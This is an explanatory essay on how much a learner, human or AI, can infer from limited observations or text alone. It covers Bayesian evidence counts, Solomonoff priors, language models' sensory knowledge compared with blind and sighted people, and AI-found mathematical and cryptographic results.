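If A is true, (y − m)² averages s² and (y − m − d)² averages s² + d². Each reading therefore adds d²/2s² on average to the logarithm of the odds. Starting from even odds, the number of readings needed is about

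n = 2s² ln(odds) / d²

For the apples, A could be the theory that they attract each other and B the theory that they don't, so d is 1.3 nanometres. If a webcam locates an apple to within 1 millimetre and the learner wants odds of 1,000 to 1, it needs about 8 trillion ten-second clips, which would take one camera 2.5 million years to film.

Even that estimate is too optimistic, because it assumes each apple falls for ten seconds. On Earth, an apple would drop 490 metres in that time, so the clips would have to show apples floating in a spacecraft. In a one-second fall, the sideways movement is a hundred times smaller, so the learner needs 10,000 times as many clips.

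| Noise in one reading | Ten-second clips needed | One-second clips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 8 trillion | 80 quadrillion |
| 1 micrometre | 8 million | 80 billion |
| 1 nanometre | 8 | 80,000 |

A sensor 1,000 times finer needs only a millionth as many clips, so a better instrument can help more than any number of extra recordings. The formula does not include the learner's intelligence, which can help only indirectly, as with pooled reports. The learner can use it either to find something else in the scene for which d is larger or to explain part of the noise.

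The noise also has to be independent from clip to clip, which it isn't outdoors. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, by titotal's estimate, which is more than seven billion times the gravitational attraction between two apples. Random gusts would average out, but the apples also alter the flow of air around each other. If this nudges them together by a few nanometres in every clip, more clips will only make the learner surer of a false attraction. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in the 1790s with equipment built for the purpose, including balls of about 160 kilograms and a case to keep out draughts.

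If d is zero, no number of observations is enough. A falling apple brings d very close to zero when the choice is between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity. General relativity changes the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface by less than one part in a billion, or about 0.7 nanometres over a one-metre fall. The learner can't use even that difference, because it doesn't know the Earth's mass and has to estimate the strength of gravity from the fall itself, and both theories can fit whatever value it finds.

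Astronomers had better evidence in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory predicts. The post gives 38 arcseconds. If the astronomers' error was 10 arcseconds, the formula gives odds of about 10,000 to 1 against Newton's theory with the known planets, from a single determination of the shift. But an unseen planet of the right size and orbit would have produced the same shift, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who found the discrepancy in 1859, suspected there was one near the Sun. To tell this explanation from Einstein's, astronomers had to look for the planet or measure something else, such as the bending of starlight during an eclipse.

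Some commenters on the post objected that a real photograph contains much more than a falling object. Water drops on the apple bend light, shadows show the position of the lamp or the Sun, and a learner might get from the behaviour of light to electromagnetism and then to relativity, which is a better route than watching the apple fall. titotal answered that a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, which are not enough to reconstruct a spectrum. The post's own pictures also came from graphics software whose code contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a learner that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they showed.

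### Is general relativity the simpler guess?

Newton's theory and Einstein's both predict that apples fall as they do, so a learner can't use that observation to choose between them and has to rely on its prior. titotal's post treats Newton's theory as the default that evidence must overturn. In the strongest reply in the comments, one commenter doubted that it deserves this status, because general relativity might be about as simple, or simpler, to a mind that knew curved geometry as well as we know flat geometry.

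titotal found this hard to believe. Newton's law needs fewer symbols, and anyone who had to program a falling apple would use it, or something cruder still. The commenter replied that ease of simulation is a different matter. A speed prior favours theories that a computer can run quickly, whereas Solomonoff's prior favours theories that are short to state, and Einstein's field equation fits on one line. Of course, the line is short only for a reader who already knows what its symbols mean. But the same is true of Newton's law, which takes flat space for granted.

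Suppose general relativity takes k more bits to specify than Newton's theory. A simplicity prior then gives it 2^(−k) times the weight, which is about a thousandth if k is 10 and one part in 10³⁰ if k is 100. Nobody in the exchange calculated k, but its value matters less when observations can distinguish the theories. To overcome a 100-bit handicap and reach odds of 1,000 to 1, the learner needs evidence that shifts the log-odds by ln(2¹⁰⁰ × 1,000), or about 76, compared with 6.9 if the theories start with equal weight. That takes only about 11 times as many observations. If d is zero, though, no number of observations removes the handicap, and the odds depend only on k.

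There may be no single correct value of k. Ebtekar and colleagues stress that the length of a description depends on the language it is in, and that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. But a learner needs some preference. They give the example of an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and wants to know what 0 gives. About 288 quintillion rules fit, and they split equally among the 19 possible answers, so a learner that considered all the rules equally likely could do no better than guess, however intelligent it was. Most people would say 0, but the rule "x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping the remainder after division by 19" fits just as well and gives 9.

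Other commenters argued about what a Solomonoff program has to contain besides the laws of physics. One guessed that general relativity or quantum field theory would take less than a kilobyte to specify, and another recalled Yudkowsky putting the laws of physics at about 500 bits. A single frame has far more bits than that. But the program has to output pixels, so it must also describe a camera, a planet and the apples on it. One commenter expected these "bridge rules" to need far more bits than the laws of physics. The ideal reasoner might then prefer a world with more complicated laws than Newton's, if pictures like these were easier to produce there. The reply was that a megabyte would probably be enough for the bridge rules and that a short video contains more than that. Both estimates of the bridge rules are guesses, but the objection weakens the argument that physics must be easy to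 infer because its laws are short.

### Listing a theory and acting on it

Before the first frame arrives, Solomonoff's mixture already contains programs that calculate the predictions of general relativity, along with programs for every other computable theory. The claim that the ideal reasoner is considering general relativity is therefore almost uninformative. It would be more informative about a real superintelligence, because thinking of the right equations is hard, and Yudkowsky could well be correct in that narrower sense.

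To act on a theory it has thought of, a learner needs to consider it probable enough compared with rivals that recommend doing something else. Relativity predicts that clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks at ground level, which would soon put positions wrong by kilometres if uncorrected. A learner that had seen only an apple would list both this prediction and the prediction that the clocks agree, but would have no good reason to build in the correction. It would still know which measurement to make. Engineers faced much the same choice when the United States launched a test satellite for the navigation system in 1977. They made the correction switchable and flew the clock without it for about three weeks to see whether it was needed.

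One commenter defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that Einstein was confident in general relativity before anyone had confirmed it, and argued that a superintelligence would differ from him only in degree. But Einstein started from special relativity, which rested on Maxwell's equations and experiments with light. titotal accepted that general relativity could count as the simplest theory for someone who knew all that. The commenter who had raised the point about simplicity declined to defend the three-frame claim, so the two did not disagree much about what could be inferred from three frames with no other knowledge.

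A superintelligent learner with access to the written record would not have to start from a few observations. It would have Maxwell's equations and the data on Mercury before it saw an apple. Ebtekar and colleagues call everything a learner can already look up its information vantage point. They prove that, from a given vantage point, another predictor can do substantially better than Solomonoff induction only if its code already contains further information about the data. No amount of computation creates such information. They speculate that with unlimited computing power even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but they say a learner of the past could not be expected to supply things such as readings from modern telescopes.

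### How far trained models are from the ideal

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would infer the law of gravity from orbits. They trained it on simulated planets until it could accurately predict orbits in new solar systems, then trained it further on a small set of examples of the force acting on a planet. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed very few examples to predict these forces correctly. Instead, the predicted forces fitted no sensible law, and the law they seemed to follow changed with the sample of solar systems. The model's training data contained 20 billion tokens, so a shortage of observations is unlikely to explain the failure.

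Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the way Vafa's group had encoded positions. The group had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary code, so the model began training with no information about which bins were close together in space. It learned only an imprecise map of space, and without accurate distances it could not work out a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The transformer then learned to fit ellipses, as Johannes Kepler had done. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces.

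None of the three changes involves gravity, so this is good evidence that a modest prior can fix a failure that billions of observations did not. But Liu's team knew which law they were looking for, and it is a large hint to know that in Newton's mechanics the last two positions are enough to predict the next. If the law were unknown, someone would have to guess which restriction helps.

Zenil and colleagues argue that training a language model to predict the next token does not by itself produce Solomonoff induction, because the training rewards matching the training text and does not favour short programs. They tested 26 models of up to 35 billion parameters on streams of the digits 0, 1 and 2, comparing each with a simple code that predicts the next digit from how often each has appeared so far. A mixture of predictors that gave this code a weight of one tenth would never need more than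 log₂ 10, or 3.32, extra bits to encode a stream. After 24 digits, every model exceeded that limit on its worst stream. The best model needed 4.5 extra bits, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

Zenil chose the one-tenth weight, and a mixture with a smaller weight may trail by more. Over 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as such a mixture would, while three others that the team followed kept falling further behind. To treat the models as digit predictors, the team also discarded the probability they gave to anything other than digits, which was as high as 83 percent in one case. So the tests are good evidence that these models don't behave like that particular ideal mixture, but weaker evidence about how well they reason in general. The tests did not include the strongest systems of 2026, which Zenil and colleagues consider better candidates because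 they also build and run explicit programs.

Wan and Mei had claimed that lowering a model's prediction error approximates Solomonoff's prior. Their construction turns a trained model into a family of programs whose combined weight is a lower bound on M(x) that rises as the model improves. Zenil and colleagues answer that a rising lower bound can still be far from the true value, and that Wan and Mei's later version simply assumes it is close. Ebtekar and colleagues, who were not replying to Zenil, think that frontier systems may roughly approximate the ideal, which could be true even if Zenil and colleagues are right. They cite experiments in which networks trained on the output of random programs learned to predict new sequences, and signs that neural networks favour functions a much smaller network could compute.

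Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, proved that a predictor can be almost ideal on average and still fail badly in a world to which the ideal predictor gives little prior probability. Suppose some early run of data has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. A predictor could guess at random for the next ten million bits after that run, and this would add only about 0.01 bits to its average loss. If the run did turn up, though, its predictions would be useless for all ten million bits. Good average results on familiar problems are therefore poor evidence about how a model would handle an unfamiliar law of nature. Li and Teng suggest adding training data for rare kinds of problem, which works if somebody knows in advance which kinds to include.

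Zenil and colleagues also ran a small test of inference from few observations. They listed 11,250 rules for generating bits, picked 48 of them, and showed each method only the first 16 bits that a rule produced. A small transformer trained on those 16 bits predicted 54 percent of the next 64 correctly, barely better than chance. A method that averaged the predictions of all the listed rules that fitted the 16 bits scored 75 percent. Giving shorter rules more weight in the average lowered the score to 65 percent. Both averaging methods had an advantage over the transformer because the list always included the correct rule.

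A program-searching learner then started from eight bits and continued for 14 rounds. When it added its own predictions to the evidence, it stayed consistent with that evidence but found the true rule in one case out of 48. When it received one true bit per round from a random position, it found the rule in 42 cases. When it could request the bit on which its leading candidates differed most, it found the rule in all 48, in five rounds on average. That total of about 13 bits is close to the minimum, since singling out one rule among 11,250 takes between 13 and 14 answers that each rule out half the remaining candidates.

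## What text alone teaches about things never sensed

A learner that had only read would know the colour of strawberries, the smell of petrol and the weight of a hammer entirely from other people's words. People born blind learn about colour in much the same way. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny describes a view, going back to the philosopher John Locke, that they could memorise that marigolds are yellow and tomatoes are red but would miss any deeper understanding of colour (National Eye Institute, 2021).

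### What people born blind know about colour and animals

Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University found that blind adults showed little agreement about the usual colours of familiar things such as strawberries and stop signs, but made the same predictions as sighted people about unfamiliar objects. The blog entry *Theories of color among blind people* (2021) reproduces posts in which Judy Kim, the study's first author, summarised these results. Both groups reasoned from the kind of object and how colour mattered to it. For example, specimens of a new kind of fruit should be much the same colour, while a new gadget could come in any colour unless its colour affected how people used it.

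Kim argues that people learn explanations of colour more readily than arbitrary pairings of objects with colours. Barratt, who wrote about the study for the British Psychological Society, thinks the explanations almost certainly come from language. Explanations may be easier to learn because many different conversations support the same one, while sighted families have little reason to mention that strawberries are red. A superintelligent learner with the whole written record would not have that difficulty, because it could find the colour of strawberries in many books.

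Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people born blind with two groups of sighted people. The participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. According to AOP's *Elephant or hippo* (2019), blind and sighted participants agreed that dolphins were shaped like sharks and that sloths had a similar texture to grizzly bears, but they differed on colour. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, mention that everyone in the same study ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted participants ranked bears above cows.

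Researchers have proposed that blind people infer what animals look like from what others say about them (Medical Xpress, 2019). They seem to reason largely from the kind of animal, which works better for some features than for others. If you know that an animal is a bear, you can conclude that it has four legs and fur, but not whether it is white, brown or black.

Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025), in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, looked for differences between blind and sighted people that might not show up in words. They played recordings of about 60 words to 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers, who had six seconds to mime each one. Blind participants gestured for fewer animals and fewer large objects, such as bridges, than sighted participants did. The groups did not clearly differ on things that people handle, such as spoons. Blind participants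 also traced outlines in the air about a quarter as often as sighted participants.

The same people then had a minute per word to write down typical features. The blind participants mentioned the shapes of the large objects more often than the sighted ones. Mamus and colleagues suggest that knowing a shape as a category, which language can supply, may differ from knowing its contours. Someone can learn from conversation that a bridge is long and arched without knowing the curve well enough to draw it. Part of the gap could also come from practice, since sighted people have watched others mime all their lives.

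Touch gives blind people some of the information that sight would have supplied. Speed and colleagues asked 17 people who had been blind since birth or early childhood and 17 sighted people to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience the things named by 100 Dutch nouns through each of six senses. On average, the blind participants rated touch 3.35 and the sighted participants rated it 2.74. The averages for vision were 4.09 and 4.36, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. The team asked about people in general because it assumed that blind participants would otherwise rate vision 0 every time. The ratings therefore show that blind people know a peacock is mainly something to look at, but not that they know what one looks like.

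Learning about a missing sense from language also starts slowly. In *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared 36 blind children aged one to almost five with sighted children who had equally large vocabularies. The blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see". Children get better at inferring meanings from context as their language develops, so a blind child may need a good deal of language before using it to learn what others learn by sight. A model trained on trillions of words is well past that stage.

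### Six senses in the training text

Blind people have handled spoons and heard cows, so their knowledge of the world never comes from words alone. A text-only model, a language model trained without images, sound or other sensor input, is a purer case of learning from words. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) opens with an imagined expedition to a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving a huge archive of text. The question is how much the visitors could learn from it about what those beings saw, heard and tasted.

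The team tried a version of this on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models now several generations old. Each prompt described two stimuli in writing, such as two colours written as the codes web designers use, and asked how similar they were. The team averaged ten answers per pair and compared the averages with human judgments.

A correlation can be turned into bits. If the model's ratings and the human ratings jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution with correlation r, the mutual information between them is

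I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

The table applies this formula to the best result for each sense. The bit values are approximate because real ratings do not follow a bell curve exactly.

| Stimuli | Best model | Correlation with people | Bits per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 | 1.35 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
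| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Timbre | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Measured in bits, the model's answer about two pitches carries almost ten times as much information as its answer about the timbre of two instruments. The models' pitch ratings also matched a pattern found in Western listeners, who hear notes an octave apart as more alike than notes slightly closer together. The models could have learned this from text, because notes an octave apart share a name and people have been writing about musical intervals for centuries. Far fewer people have written about how an oboe's sound compares with an English horn's.

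Marjieh and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the perceptual information in language. By the data processing inequality, if a model knows about human judgments only through its training text, the text must contain at least as much information about them as the model's answers do. A low score for timbre can mean either that the text contains little about timbre or that GPT-3.5 failed to extract what was there, and the experiment doesn't show which. A superintelligent learner might learn more from the same text.

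The bound holds only if the models got no information about the human judgments by another route, and they may have. Each prompt included three real human ratings to show the format, but these were the same three every time and could reveal little about the other pairs. Four of the six sets of human judgments came from earlier publications that the models might have read. The pitch and consonant data were new, and GPT-4 still scored 0.92 on pitch and 0.57 on consonants. The consonant score is better than it looks, because two halves of the human group agreed with each other at only 0.46.

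The colour codes are a bigger problem. A code specifies how much red, green and blue light to mix, and engineers chose those three lights to suit human eyes. Subtracting one code from another would give a rough idea of how different two colours look. This information also comes from text, in a sense, but the text is the question itself, and the model would lack the information if it had only the words "crimson" and "teal".

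GPT-4's lead over the average of the other models was similar for colour (0.15), pitch (0.16) and consonants (0.14). GPT-4 had also trained on images, but that should have helped it most with colour, so Marjieh and colleagues attributed the improvement to better training on text.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

Similarity judgments cover a small, well-defined set of stimuli, but *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covers a large part of everyday vocabulary. The study took human ratings of some 4,442 words from two collections and had four models rate the same words. Seven of the rated features don't concern a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measure how strongly people experience the thing through a given sense, and five measure how much they experience it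 through actions of a part of the body, such as the hand or the torso.

Xu and colleagues then compared how closely a model agreed with individual people with how closely those people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Features | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
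| Not tied to a sense or movement | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which had trained only on text, matched people on none of the sensory or motor features. GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images, but only GPT-4 matched people on any of these features. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement were especially poor because people may write less about it, or because it may depend more on having a body. The first explanation would also fit the difficulty of writing down physical skills.

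To test whether the images had helped, Xu and colleagues measured how closely people's ratings on each feature follow their ratings for vision. The more visual a feature was, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this relation accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in the improvements. From PaLM 2 to Gemini, it accounted for 26 percent. This suggests that the images helped, but the models in each pair also differed in many other ways, and the companies do not publish the details. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed comparably to GPT-4, which counts against that explanation. Better training on text may be able to produce much of the improvement that seemed to come from the images.

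Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on this work, ask how much sensory experience is already embedded in language. If language does contain it, a model could have learned it and still give poor ratings. An experiment by Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, suggests that this happens. They trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of 2,358 English words, then used 1,572 other words to test whether those that are close together for people were also close for the model. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

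Ratings of one set of words do not contain the ratings of another, so GPT-4o-mini must already have had much of the necessary knowledge. Training on Dutch ratings raised its English score to 0.58, which makes it unlikely that the model had learned only habits of wording. Before the extra training, its ratings for vision had correlated with people's at −0.08. A lack of pictures does not explain that result well, because the model accepts images. The improvement was narrow, however. When the team turned the ratings into a question-and-answer exercise, the model did no better than before on five of the 11 features.

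A model can also do badly on one task and well on another that needs the same knowledge. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, abstract words such as "justice" and asked for whatever properties or situations came to mind. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, inner states, social matters and word association. The models produced more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. Across 293 words, the best model's profile correlated with the human one at 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In a second experiment with different words, the figures were 0.37 and 0.92. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

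When Chlapanis and colleagues instead had the models rate how strongly words relate to qualities such as colour and emotion, the best correlation was 0.76, not far below the human figure of 0.87. The models apparently contained most of the information the ratings required but did not produce it unprompted. The gap in free answers also looks somewhat larger than it is, for two reasons. The human figure compares the averages of whole groups, which agree much better than two individuals would. And models trained only to predict text resembled people moderately more than those trained further as assistants, so some of the difference comes from that later training. What a learner mentions first is also a poor guide to what it could work out if it needed to.

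### Learning to see from code

The models in these comparisons were already trained, so nobody could tell which parts of their training text had produced which abilities. For *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran more than 100 controlled experiments in which they trained their own language models, of up to 13 billion parameters, on text alone and varied what the text was about. They then connected each model to a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into numbers the language model can use. After comparatively brief training on images, the models answered questions about images from 16 public tests. The experiments that compared different texts kept the image training the same, so differences in the scores came from the text.

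A small amount of text describing the visible world helped prepare a learner to see it, but adding more made little difference. Adding text with a lot of reasoning in it, such as code, mathematics and science, kept raising the scores until such text made up 75 percent of the total. In a finer search, the best mixture had about 60 percent reasoning text and 15 percent visual description, and scored 32.7 on average. A mixture with the same share of reasoning text but 30 percent visual description scored 31.6. The differences were small, with all the mixtures in that search scoring between 30.7 and 32.7.

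Training on code can help a model answer questions about pictures because many of these questions are hard mainly for the reasoning they require. In one of Han's examples, the model has to see two boxes drawn around a fork, then apply a definition given in the question to decide which fits more tightly. Models trained on more code gave longer and more coherent explanations of their answers, although a second model rated fewer than 10 percent of the explanations as sound even at best.

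Han and colleagues distinguish this reasoning ability from perception, the ability to make out what a picture shows. Across 105 models with 3 billion parameters each, the two tests that depend mostly on perception correlated with each other at 0.37, and the two that depend more on reasoning at 0.33. Correlations between the two kinds of test were very weak or slightly negative. None of these correlations is strong, so on their own they would leave the distinction in doubt. Changing the vision encoder gave better evidence. The benefit of reading more reasoning text was nearly the same with three different encoders, but the perception results varied. Perception also declined most when the team removed perceptual examples from the training on pictures.

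A broad sample of web pages helped perception most, especially in noticing smaller objects, though no particular kind of text stood out as its source. Han and colleagues suspect that varied text mentions many things that a more specialised collection would leave out.

The experiments don't show why visual description stopped helping, which matters for judging how much a superintelligent learner could get from it. Written descriptions of the visible world may repeat each other so much that each new one adds almost nothing, in which case even a perfect reader would soon learn everything in them. Or better readers might have found more in the same descriptions. These were small models that had read 30 billion tokens each, and the tests measured only how well they could answer questions about pictures afterwards.

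### Whether different inputs lead to the same picture of the world

Han and colleagues see their results as support for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which they credit to Huh and colleagues (2024). The hypothesis is that as models grow and learn from more varied data and tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text or images. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, text and images are two shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner could work out the world's structure from either.

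The usual test needs a set of pictures with captions. For each picture i, take the k pictures that a vision model represents as most similar to it, and call them Aᵢ. Then take the k captions that a language model represents as most similar to caption i, and call them Bᵢ. With n pictures, the alignment score is the average overlap:

(1/n) Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Han and colleagues used k = 20, so a picture contributes 0.25 if five of its 20 neighbours also appear among its caption's neighbours.

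Han and colleagues measured how closely language models that had never seen an image aligned with three vision models. Alignment generally rose as the share of reasoning text in the training data increased, peaked at 75 percent, and fell when the models read only reasoning text. They hypothesize that code and mathematics share an abstract structure with the visual world, but that a model also needs ordinary vocabulary to connect that structure to things. One uneven curve is not much support for this hypothesis.

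Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, compared how 67 language models arranged concepts internally when naming things from descriptions. The models that did well at the task had similar arrangements, while those that did badly differed from the good ones and from each other. The researchers also tested whether LLaMA3-70B's arrangement, learned only from text, could predict people's judgments about pictures. People had looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. The model's arrangement predicted their choice 52 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing and 43 percent for an older method based on word statistics.

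Language models may agree with one another because they were trained on many of the same pages. Chlapanis and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results, in which the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people. Agreement between a text model and a vision model is better evidence of convergence, though captions still describe what a person chose to mention about the picture. In Han's experiments, the results for perception depended on which vision encoder the model had, which one would not expect if all models converged on the same representation.

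The hypothesis that learners with different inputs converge on the same picture of the world can't be true of everything. Suppose two possible worlds differ only in which of two beetles is shinier, and nobody in either world ever wrote about it or about anything that depends on it. The libraries in the two worlds would be identical, so a reader couldn't tell from them which beetle is shinier. A camera would show the difference. Learners can converge only on facts that show up in all of their inputs, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how many facts do.

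A reader can know exactly how similar things are to each other and still not know which is which. Suppose a reader knows only the exact similarities between twelve evenly spaced hues on a colour wheel. The wheel could be turned to any of 12 positions, and flipped over, without changing any of those similarities, so there are 24 ways to match the reader's hues to real ones, or log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits of uncertainty. Two labelled examples remove this uncertainty, provided the hues are not directly opposite each other. Real libraries are much more helpful, because they also contain the wavelengths of light and the fact that the sky is blue.

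### What agreement with people measures

Most of the evidence about text-only learning comes from comparing a learner's answers with human judgements, which can be wrong. For example, people tend to think that red is heavier than yellow. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who became blind early in life think so too, though less strongly. A model that rated red as heavier would agree with both groups, but it would have learned a fact about people rather than about weight, because colours have no weight.

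Sighted participants ranked bears as larger than cows, and blind participants did not. But a dairy cow commonly weighs more than 600 kilograms, which is more than most bears weigh. By weight, at least, the sighted participants were usually wrong, so the difference may not reflect a gap in the blind participants' knowledge. A learner that had read the body weights in zoology books would disagree with the sighted participants, and would be marked wrong in any study that used their answers as the standard.

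*Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people disagree more about how similar two birds are, such as a crow and a dove, than about how similar two places are, such as a swamp and a bay. Sighted people in industrial societies mostly compare animals by appearance, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on how the animals behave and where they live. Low agreement with the average sighted person could therefore be a sign of ignorance or of expertise, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which.

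The ratings for pitch and colour could agree so closely with people's only if text contained information about hearing and sight, which refutes the strongest claims that the senses are necessary. But such tests measure knowledge of human experience, so a learner can get full marks without knowing anything that people don't. To test knowledge of strawberries themselves, one could ask how much green light a ripe one reflects at 550 nanometres and check the answer with a spectrometer. A learner that had read the published measurements could get this right, but very few people could, however many strawberries they had seen.

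## New knowledge drawn from existing records

Some facts are in print because somebody measured them, such as how much green light a ripe strawberry reflects. Other facts follow from the published record although nobody has stated them. On two nights in May 1795, the French astronomer Michel Lalande recorded the position of what he took to be a faint star. The positions disagreed, so he marked one as doubtful. The object was Neptune, which had moved between the two observations and which astronomers did not identify as a planet until 1846.

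By the data processing inequality, reasoning cannot add information about the world to a record. But a learner that has not yet worked out what a record implies is more uncertain than it needs to be. Sometimes the pieces are in different places. Suppose a spy encrypts a yes-or-no message by tossing a coin and reversing the message if it lands heads. One archive keeps the encrypted message A, and another keeps the result of the toss, B. If yes and no were equally likely, neither archive alone gives any information about the message X, but the two together give all of it:

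I(X;A) = I(X;B) = 0, but I(X;A,B) = 1 bit

In other cases everything is in one place and the reasoning is simply too long or too hard for anyone to have done it.

### Answers that need no measurement

Mathematics is the purest example, because the definitions and axioms already determine the answer. On 23 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic and, later that day, OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s.

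The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. Both start by multiplying together one entry from each row and column, in every possible way. The permanent adds up all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the rest. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) works out both for the grid of the digits 1 to 9, which has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

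A grid with 20 rows has 2.4 quintillion such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut for the determinant, which the method taught in linear algebra courses finds in a few thousand steps. Nobody had found a similar shortcut for the permanent. The proofs show that none exists for a method that uses only addition and multiplication. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, Anthropic proved that for some constant c the number of operations is at least

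exp(c (ln n)^(4/3)) = n^(c (ln n)^(1/3))

This bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, because its exponent grows without limit as n does, while a polynomial such as n¹⁰ has a fixed exponent. The exponent grows slowly. If c is 1, it reaches 10 only when n has 435 digits. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and is slightly weaker. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the number actually required could be far higher than either bound.

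Both proofs seem to end with diagonalization, a technique Georg Cantor was using in the nineteenth century. Mathematicians had also built an ambitious research programme around a closely related question, but neither proof uses it. So people had some of the tools for decades without being able to combine them. This is strong evidence that better thinking can extract a great deal from existing knowledge, at least where that knowledge is enough to settle the question.

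Checking also took little time. Both companies supplied versions of their proofs for Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the system that found it. Human understanding can take much longer. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI.

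The VP ≠ VNP proofs don't settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A computer handles individual bits, and Gil points out that some trick with them might still make the permanent easy to compute. Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP only from 95 to 96 percent.

A published cipher is nearly as self-contained as a mathematical problem, because its design determines how easy it is to break. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that researchers using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. They also improved on earlier attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use.

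### Where the NSA's numbers came from

Another cryptographic problem was historical. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign and protect data. Each curve depends on a 160-bit number called a seed. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explaining where it got them, and some people suspected it had chosen them to produce curves it could break.

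According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that the NSA's Jerry Solinas had fed a joke into a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled number. The joke asked for something like a pay rise for Solinas and a colleague, but nobody remembered the wording. Amateur investigators searched for it, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer.

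Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of its model Claude without mentioning the joke. In less than half an hour, Claude found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which the NSA's program had started from the computer's clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) checked the claim with a separate program and got the same seeds. The seed for P-256, for example, is the 1,842nd the generator produces when started from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

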